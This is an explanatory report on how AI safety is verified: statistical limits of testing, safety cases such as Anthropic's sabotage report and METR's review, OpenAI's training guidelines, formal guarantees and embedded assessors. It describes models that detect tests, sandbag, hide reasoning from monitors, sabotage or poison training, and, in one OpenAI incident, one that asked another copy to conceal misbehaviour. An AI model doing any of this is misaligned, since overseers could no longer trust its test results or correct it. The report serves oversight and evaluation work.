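Auditors failed in all 30 attempts to detect a model's planted loyalty to a politician, but their true detection rate could still have been almost 10%. The same arithmetic applies when testers look for failures and find none. Their result limits how high the failure rate could be, but even a tiny rate can mean many failures in a product with millions of users. Developers have therefore begun to combine test results with other evidence in written arguments called safety cases.

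### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. If testers run *n* tests that are independent and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, they rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

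Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

When a system passes every test, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about three divided by the number of tests. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one failure in 1,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot show that. A service with a million uses a day could be failing 1,000 times a day and still have had about a one-in-20 chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

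The testers would need three million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 takes about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000.

### Software too critical to certify by testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Regulators expect failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA showed that testing cannot establish such a low rate. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

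Butler and Finelli also examined a popular remedy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, they will both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so someone has to show that the failures are independent. Showing that two versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that a single program almost never fails. A developer that puts several safeguards around a model has the same difficulty.

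Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from the other side in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered how much a clean record tells us about the future if we know nothing else about the program. After *T* hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

*T* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

A program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year, and about a 9% chance of lasting ten more. Anyone who expects it to go much longer without failing needs other evidence, such as a very simple design or long experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify claiming a failure probability near one in a billion.

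Flight software has to run in real time, but a developer can test a language model with thousands of short chats at once. If each chat cost one cent, three billion would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford. For short exchanges, making the tests independent and representative is much harder than running enough of them.

### Why tests of AI break the assumptions

The table shows how quickly 3,000 clean tests lose their value when an assumption fails.

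| Problem | What 3,000 clean tests then support |
|---|---|
| None | At most 1 failure in 1,000 uses |
| The automated judge misses half of all failures | At most 1 in 500 |
| The model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those | At most 1 in 100 |
| The tests are 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and a model always does the same thing in a given scenario | At most about 1 in 10 |
| An attacker chooses the inputs | No useful limit |

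Safety tests often repeat the same scenarios, which makes it unclear how many independent tests were run. OpenAI ran 13 simulated workplaces 100 times each to look for scheming. If a model had passed all 1,300 runs and they were independent, the upper bound on its scheming rate would be 0.23% at 95% confidence. If its behaviour depended only on the workplace, there would be only 13 independent tests, and the bound would be about 21%. The right bound is probably between these figures, which differ by a factor of about 90.

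Attackers pose a different problem because they search for inputs that make the model fail. A model that fails on one input in a billion is almost perfectly reliable for ordinary customers, but it is unsafe if an attacker can find such an input and use it repeatedly.

A clean test record also applies only to the checkpoint that was tested. Extending it to the next checkpoint requires a separate argument that nothing important has changed.

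### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers can run fewer tests if they concentrate on situations where failure is likely. In *importance sampling*, they choose risky inputs more often than these occur in real use, then correct for the difference. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 gives a model an opportunity to help with fraud. If the model passes 3,000 tests built from such conversations, the bound is one failure in 1,000 opportunities, or one in a million conversations overall. Getting the same bound from ordinary conversations would take three million tests. The smaller number of tests is not enough if the model also helps with fraud in conversations that looked harmless to the testers.

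Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center compared methods of this kind in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular token too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the models' activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling. The probability of a single token is much easier to estimate than that of a harmful plan, which a model could carry out in many different ways.

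Testers can also learn from near misses. A model chooses its reply partly at random, so one that refuses a dangerous request may still have had a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this chance for each request in a test set. They measured how the highest chances grew as they added requests, then extended the trend to the much larger number of requests a model receives in use. The forecasts worked for volumes up to 1,000 times larger than the test set.

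A developer can therefore learn from a test in which nothing visibly went wrong. But the forecast still depends on future requests resembling the tested ones, so it does little to predict a new kind of attack or a model that behaves differently outside tests.

### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is supposed to make these assumptions explicit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage AI companies to write and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

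Take a pharmacy that wants to use a chatbot. Its safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** The chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in fewer than one in 100,000 answers.
- **Argument:** It copies doses from an approved list, and a separate program blocks any answer that differs from the list.
- **Evidence:** It gave no dangerous doses in 300,000 tests based on customers' real questions.
- **Rebuttal:** The blocking program reads only English, but some customers write in Spanish.

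The pharmacy must now either answer the rebuttal, perhaps by testing the chatbot in Spanish, or narrow the claim to English. A reviewer who saw only the 300,000 clean tests might have missed the problem.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could make about catastrophic risk into four types.

| Type | What the developer argues | What could undermine it |
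|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Weak elicitation, or a model that underperforms on purpose |
| Control | Monitoring, restricted access and other measures would stop a model that tried | A method of attack that the developer's red team missed |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but would not try | A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test |
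| Deference | AI advisers with a good record judge the system to be safe | Advisers that are mistaken or share the system's faults |

As models become more capable, developers can rely less on the argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm. They have to rely more on arguments that safeguards would prevent the harm (control) or that the model would behave safely even if it could cause it (trustworthiness). Deference, which means relying on the judgment of credible AI advisers, would matter most if AI systems became too capable for people to assess directly. A real safety case usually combines several of these arguments.

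### Anthropic's practice case on sabotage

In October 2025, Anthropic published one of the first detailed cases for a frontier model, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025). It was presented as practice for obligations the company might face with more capable models. The report examines whether Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions might contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic calls this *sabotage risk*, which excludes harm that people deliberately use the model to cause.

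Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". The case relies on three claims about Opus 4 and includes, for each claim, a response to the concern that the model might have faked the evidence.

| Claim about Opus 4 | Some of the evidence | Why Anthropic thought faking was unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work | Clear errors on long tasks, and occasional mistakes in two- or three-digit arithmetic | Earlier models had the same weakness, so a model would have had to become reliable and learn to hide it almost at once |
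| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | When told to pursue a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one, it could not keep the secret task out of its written reasoning | Hiding a motive everywhere would take more reliability than it has |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next | More than a dozen kinds of behavioural test and hundreds of hours of human testing | Faking good behaviour in every test would take more skill at concealment than it has |

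These three replies depend on each other. The tests of Opus 4's goals are convincing only if it is bad at concealment, and part of the evidence for that is its unreliability at complex work. If the model were much more capable than it seemed, all three replies would weaken. The case is therefore less secure than one with three independent arguments.

Anthropic then examined nine routes to catastrophe, including poisoning a later model's training data, running secretly inside the company and distorting decisions in a major government. It found the three claims more reassuring about long, secret campaigns than about single harmful acts. It was least able to rule out the model leaking secrets to harm the company, though it also considered this route the furthest removed from a direct catastrophe.

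METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, both overall and for each of the nine routes. But METR found a serious weakness in the claim about concealment. A model that cannot hide a complicated plan may still recognise a test, or act on an unwanted goal, through unwritten reasoning that METR called "instinctual". If Opus 4 could do this, its good behaviour in alignment tests was weaker evidence than Anthropic had suggested. METR still thought significant hidden reasoning of this kind was unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

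METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. Spoiling a safety experiment might take great skill if the company checks its experiments carefully, and very little otherwise. METR was also unsurprised that auditors in Anthropic's exercises with planted goals had found such broad and easily triggered behaviour, and it saw little evidence that they would find something rarer or subtler.

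The review also improved the case. An earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with three and nine in the final version. The most important correction concerned Opus 4's training. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make monitoring that reasoning less useful. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised the report, blamed internal miscommunication and said it had moved away from the practice in newer models.

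METR's check had clear limits. METR interviewed only one employee to test Anthropic's answers, could not directly verify the company's estimates of training computation, and had to assume good faith on many points. A company determined to mislead METR might therefore have succeeded. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text for confidential information before publication, but it made no changes.

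The case was also soon out of date. By the time the report came out, Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it judged that the case covered Claude Opus 4.1 but neither of these newer models. It had seen warning signs in how they recognised tests.

Anthropic has continued the practice with models that have more serious abilities. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and, in May, the automated research section of the company's February risk report. In both cases, METR reviewed a first version and then a planned revision. By November, METR was disputing a more consequential judgement. It found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

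### OpenAI's plan for cases during training

Anthropic's pilot concerned models it had already released. But models can do damage before release, as OpenAI's did when they broke into outside systems during tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

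The document gives guidelines for writing a safety case but is not a finished one. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each increase in AI ability brings new complexity.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what a safety case would have to cover. The training team has to argue that the training is unlikely to produce misaligned behaviour. Its evidence would include reviews of the training data, searches for tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and measurements of metagaming. The team also has to show that its isolated environments would contain the model, with continuous red teaming and records that nobody can alter. Finally, it has to show that monitors would catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody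 acknowledges a high-priority alert before a deadline, the affected run pauses automatically.

Monitoring looks like the weakest part. OpenAI can measure how often a monitor catches known kinds of misbehaviour, but it has no examples of unrecognised kinds to test it on. A monitor that catches 95% of known cases might catch none of a new kind. For example, a search for known signs could easily miss the unusual words that o3 used for its graders.

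Someone other than the case's author then looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond to it. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. OpenAI should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, might invalidate the case.

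IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the leaders of a training run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, since a model that generated training data or graded other models could pass on its faults. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described similar layers for models in internal and public use.

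Outsiders have only begun to test the claims that such cases depend on. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will spend four months assessing four of them:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
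- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection. If a model can subvert its developers without leaving readable signs, a record with no known attempts proves little. METR raised a similar objection to the Opus 4 case, and it has become more pressing because OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

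### Arguing towards a chosen conclusion

A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, and its own staff write the safety case. Critics worry that the staff will start from the conclusion that the model is safe enough and collect whatever evidence supports it.

This has happened elsewhere. In 2006, a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Many of those responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. The company QinetiQ, the case's independent adviser, failed to check it properly.

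AI developers have tried three remedies. One is to assign critics, so that an employee can attack the argument without seeming disloyal. Anthropic asked its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team to review the sabotage report and published the result. OpenAI's dissent reports serve the same purpose. These critics still work for the developer, though, and an employee who writes a dissent report can object to a run but cannot veto it.

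Another remedy is for developers to state how confident they are. Anthropic wrote that it was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 lacked coherent dangerous goals, and admitted that it could not reach a consensus on a precise probability of catastrophe. That is more honest than inventing a number, but the judgement is hard to check later. METR recommended that Anthropic identify the evidence that would change its conclusion and make more predictions about models in advance. If a developer commits beforehand to stopping a run if its monitor misses more than five of 100 planted attacks, it cannot quietly decide later that eight misses are acceptable.

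Outside review has the best record so far, because METR's questions exposed a mistake about training that Anthropic had not noticed. But the verdict of "very low" risk survived the review, as it would if it was right and as it could if Anthropic had settled on it beforehand. The pilot does not show which explanation is correct, partly because little depended on it, since Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold at which Anthropic expected to need such a report. Outside review would face a harder test if a reviewer rejected the safety case for a model that Anthropic was about to release.

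### How sure, and how safe

The pause letter's phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" sets how sure a developer must be that a system is safe, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators also specify the acceptable risk in numbers. The rule of three shows how differently the required confidence and the acceptable risk affect testing. The table gives the number of tests without a failure needed to support each failure rate.

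| Confidence | 1 failure in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,000 | 3 million | 3 billion |
| 99% | 4,600 | 4.6 million | 4.6 billion |
| 99.9% | 6,900 | 6.9 million | 6.9 billion |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many tests, while showing that the failure rate is 1,000 times lower takes 1,000 times as many. But these confidence figures assume that the tests are independent and representative. For frontier models, most of the reasonable doubt is about whether the tests are representative. If there is a one in ten chance that they are badly unrepresentative, running more of the same tests does not reduce that chance.

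Doubt also accumulates within a safety case. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims, a developer who is 95% sure of each can be only about 77% sure that all five are true, and a court might well consider the remaining 23% a reasonable doubt.

Other industries also rely on more than testing to show that they meet numerical limits. Aviation regulators require a strict development process for software, with more checks where a fault would be more dangerous, rather than asking manufacturers to measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate. In nuclear power, the US regulator uses a benchmark of less than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Supporting that by experience alone would take 30,000 reactor-years without such damage, or more than 300 years for all the reactors in the United States. Engineers therefore estimate how often each pump, valve and power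 supply fails, then calculate how those failures could combine.

Such calculations can be too optimistic, so they need checking against experience. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, at least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is loose, since four of the five reactors were outside the United States.

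AI developers cannot yet even do the calculation. A model isn't built from parts with known failure rates, such as pumps and valves, and nobody has a complete list of the ways it could cause a catastrophe. Without a mathematical proof, a numerical limit for frontier models would therefore rest mostly on expert judgement.

Developers could still copy how nuclear plants operate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned and called for AI labs to run like nuclear plants. His resignation became public within a week of OpenAI's guidelines. The automatic pauses and vetoes in those guidelines resemble some nuclear practices. However, OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes, while a government regulator can order a nuclear plant to shut down.

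## Mathematical proof: certified robustness and guaranteed safe AI

A test covers only the inputs somebody tried, while a proof can cover every input of a certain kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Some researchers therefore think the most dangerous AI systems should not operate without such a proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that above some level of risk or ability, developers should have to demonstrate quantitative guarantees of safety, and that tests alone cannot supply them. Its 17 authors include Bengio and Russell, whom the Future of Life Institute (FLI) consulted on the pause letter, and Max Tegmark, FLI's president. The paper points out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. It also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built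 in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. That comparison supports theory more than proof, since bridge builders also rely on safety margins and inspections.

The guarantee they want does not have to rule out failure completely. A proved upper limit on the probability of harm would also count.

### A certificate that exists

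Image classifiers have a well-known weakness. An attacker can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, and the classifier gives a different answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a simple procedure prevents this for small enough changes. The procedure adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. No change to the image smaller than a radius *R* can alter that answer, where

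*R* = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

- *R* is a distance between images: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which sets how strong it is.
- *p*_A is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label.
- *p*_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other label.
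- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat" and 1% "dog". Then *R* = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. A classifier that labels 99% of the old cloud "cat" must therefore label much of the new cloud "cat" too. In the worst case, a shift of 0.58 lowers the "cat" share to 88%, and a shift of 1.16 lowers it to 50%, at which point "dog" could be equally common.

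A radius of 1.16 is small. Within it, an attacker could change one pixel value from black to white, or every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of images, and their best for a radius of 3 did so for 12%. Certifying larger radii takes more noise, which also lowers accuracy when there is no attack, from 67% for the first classifier to 44% for the second.

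Even this certificate depends on sampling, because nobody can calculate *p*_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. They generated the noise themselves, so the samples were independent and representative by design, which developers cannot assume of the tests they run on a chatbot.

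The certificate covers only whether the classifier's answer changes, so a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can still receive a certificate for that wrong answer.

### Why this does not work for meaning

A small distance between two images is a fair substitute for "looks the same to a person", but sentences have no comparable measure. "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by one word, and the second could kill someone. A paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. An attacker can rewrite a forbidden request as a scene from a novel, changing most of the words while still asking for the same thing.

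Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by changing what counts as noise. *CluCERT* (2025) hides random words and replaces them with similar ones, then takes the classifier's most common label. Its certificates cover a limited number of word substitutions and apply to a classifier that chooses from a fixed set of labels, whereas a chatbot can write almost anything. For models that accept both pictures and text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers certificates that cover only changes to the picture, and concludes that a meaningful extension to text "will require new conceptual and algorithmic advances".

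### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what happens in the world, which a certificate for a single answer cannot give. Their approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

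"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the world model, the safety specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Each has its own scale, so level 5 on one does not correspond to level 5 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator trained on data | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
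| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic that uses learned definitions of some concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
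| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
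| 9 | | | Proved upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Only verifiers at level 8 or above give strong guarantees. Petri, the automated auditor, would be at about level 4.

### A controller for a power grid

Dalrymple and colleagues hope to protect infrastructure, including power grids. An AI system might, for example, decide every ten seconds how much power a grid's batteries should supply or absorb. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz, and a large drop can cause blackouts.

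- **World model:** Between two decisions, the frequency can drift by at most 0.2 hertz, whatever customers do and whichever single power station fails.
- **Safety specification:** The frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.
- **Verifier:** A program approves an action only if it can prove that the frequency will stay within those limits in every case the model allows.

The verifier can approve any action that brings the frequency to between 49.7 and 50.3 hertz, because a further drift of 0.2 hertz would still be safe. It needs no information about how the AI system chose the action, so the controller could be a neural network that nobody understands, which is a large part of the approach's appeal.

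If no proposed action passes, a simpler backup controller takes over. A monitor also compares the model's predictions with measurements. If the frequency drifts by 0.3 hertz between decisions, the model is wrong and the backup takes over.

The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, the proof supports a 99% chance of staying within the limits for a day. Over a year, which has more than three million steps, the proof supports only about a 4% chance. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest guarantees for short periods, after which the system returns to a safe mode unless the verifier approves the next period.

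Proving in advance that a neural network will always keep a grid stable is much harder than checking one action, and may not be feasible. An alternative is a *certificate function*, which assigns a number to every state of the grid, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the controller always lowers the number, the grid cannot leave the safe region. Finding such a function is hard, but an AI system can search for one, and checking it is far easier.

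### What ARIA's programme has produced

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. It began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. Its original aim was close to the pause letter's. ARIA hoped to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, this demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

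Most of the work so far is groundwork. ARIA has paid mathematicians to develop languages for writing world models and specifications. It has also funded nine teams to work on applications in areas such as infrastructure and healthcare (University of Oxford, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes one team that interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The team is now building and testing products with companies.

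The programme's aims have changed. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned machine-learning track and moved its £18 million to software tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems such as grids. The programme's assumption that developers might not make high-risk models openly available had turned out to be wrong. By May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

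ARIA's programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Eight projects have received £22 million for work ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Good evidence that this can work comes from an earlier US defence programme, in which formally verified components withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But a proof that a firewall is secure is not evidence about the aims of the AI system that wrote it. ARIA changed course partly because of politics and the pace of progress, so the change is only weak evidence that gatekeepers cannot work.

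### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies only to a simplified model of the world. He gives the example of NASA's Perseverance mission, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the spacecraft would land on Mars or that a transistor would not fail. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

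*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be true without being exact. The grid model bounds how far the frequency can drift without predicting the frequency itself, and the proof needs only that bound. Every approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

This is a good reply for grids, but if the engineers were so unsure that they had to allow a drift of 0.6 hertz, the verifier could not approve any action. One critic called it "risible" to claim that such models could be both true and useful for the systems that matter. Researchers are trying to reduce this trade-off between truth and usefulness. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), for example, proposes that agents learn models whose errors people can measure and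 analyse formally.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to be dangerous, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. That may be true, but the model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can audit.

### Harm and people

Nobody has a formal definition of harm that would cover a general-purpose assistant. Whether advice is harmful can depend on the user's health, finances or plans. A developer could instead forbid advice that the model "believes" to be harmful, but would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Simpler rules are risky too, because a capable system may find actions that satisfy a rule but defeat its purpose. For example, the grid controller could keep the frequency within its limits by cutting power to half the country.

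Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, argued in the comments on Dickson's essay that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another commenter replied that a programmer might prove that a program always behaves as intended, but could not prove that its ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. That proof would need a description of every system the program might reach.

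Omohundro concentrates on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. The 2024 paper's examples include login systems that nobody can enter without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. These would be valuable, and their narrow scope makes the specifications manageable. But a synthesiser that provably rejects every sequence on a list could still make a dangerous one that is not on it.

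People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of possible human behaviour and requiring the proof to hold for all of it. This works for electricity customers, whose demand has physical limits. It is hard to see how it would work for a chatbot that could manipulate its users. If the world model allows for any reaction to a message, the verifier has to reject every message, and nobody knows how to set tighter limits that are certain to hold.

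### Cheaper proofs

Formal verification has long required so much expert labour that engineers mostly reserve it for small, critical programs. AI systems that write computer-checked proofs may remove this obstacle, and ARIA is funding its eight cybersecurity projects to test whether they can do so for production-grade software and hardware. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist in formal methods, using many AI agents and consumer subscriptions, built a system in five weeks, from the application down to the chip design, with machine verification at each layer. People without that expertise might need longer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make verification feasible for many infrastructure components that were previously too expensive to verify.

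People do not have to trust the AI system that writes a proof, because a small, separate program checks every step. This checker is also harder to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof must cover all cases. But it does not check whether the statement proved is the one people needed. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI system can prove this in seconds.

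AI systems can also help write specifications, but less reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, finds that translations from ordinary language into formal language usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning, so a valid proof can give false assurance. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that a proof depends on the formal description matching the system in use, which someone has to check separately.

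As verification scales up, Ammann expects that people will mostly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, and will have to examine them carefully. Some of that work is political. An engineer can calculate how much battery capacity would cut the risk of a blackout from once in ten years to once in a hundred, but the people who pay for the batteries and live with the blackouts have a claim to decide which risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want limits on risk to be set through collective deliberation, and ARIA is funding research on how to organise it.

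## Outside assessors inside the companies

Proofs and safety cases depend on facts about the company that uses the model. A safety case might assume that a monitor watches every copy of a model working inside the company. An outsider who receives only the finished model cannot check whether one does. In 2026, outside assessors therefore began to examine developers as well as their models, and some now work in the developers' offices as *embedded assessors*.

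### What a test before release leaves out

In November 2025, OpenAI described its outside testing mainly as work on model checkpoints before deployment. But developers use models internally long before releasing them. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, has thousands of copies write code for its own staff until April, and then gives outsiders a week with it. If one copy weakened the security of the company's servers in February, the outside test would come two months too late to prevent it.

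Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to alerts. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than in ordinary use.

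METR reached a similar view when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI shared reports of internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, since OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would have to work out whether the model had improved or had learned to evade the monitors. METR thought no ordinary test before release could settle this.

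### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The table shows what an assessor gains from each further kind of access.

| What the assessor can use | A question this can help answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's inputs and outputs | Can the model break into a practice network? | Did it hold back because it noticed the test? |
| Its written reasoning, and a version without safeguards | Did it write that this was a test? | Did it notice without writing so? |
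| Its weights, activations and earlier checkpoints | When in training did a bad habit appear? | Did the company's monitors catch it? |
| The company's records, systems and staff | Do monitors cover every internal use? | What happened that nobody recorded or noticed? |

Apollo Research and several universities had already argued, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that auditors need to look inside the model. Embedded assessors can also examine the company, which is the last row of the table.

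An auditor who sees every document a company offers may still be unable to tell whether it withheld others, so more access does not automatically justify more confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for outside verification of developers' claims, therefore grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels. These run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The company assessments of 2026 belong near the bottom of that scale because they were short and relied heavily on the companies' honesty.

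### METR's pilot with four companies

METR first tried the broader approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, got that company's approval to disclose any non-public information, and then wrote the public report.

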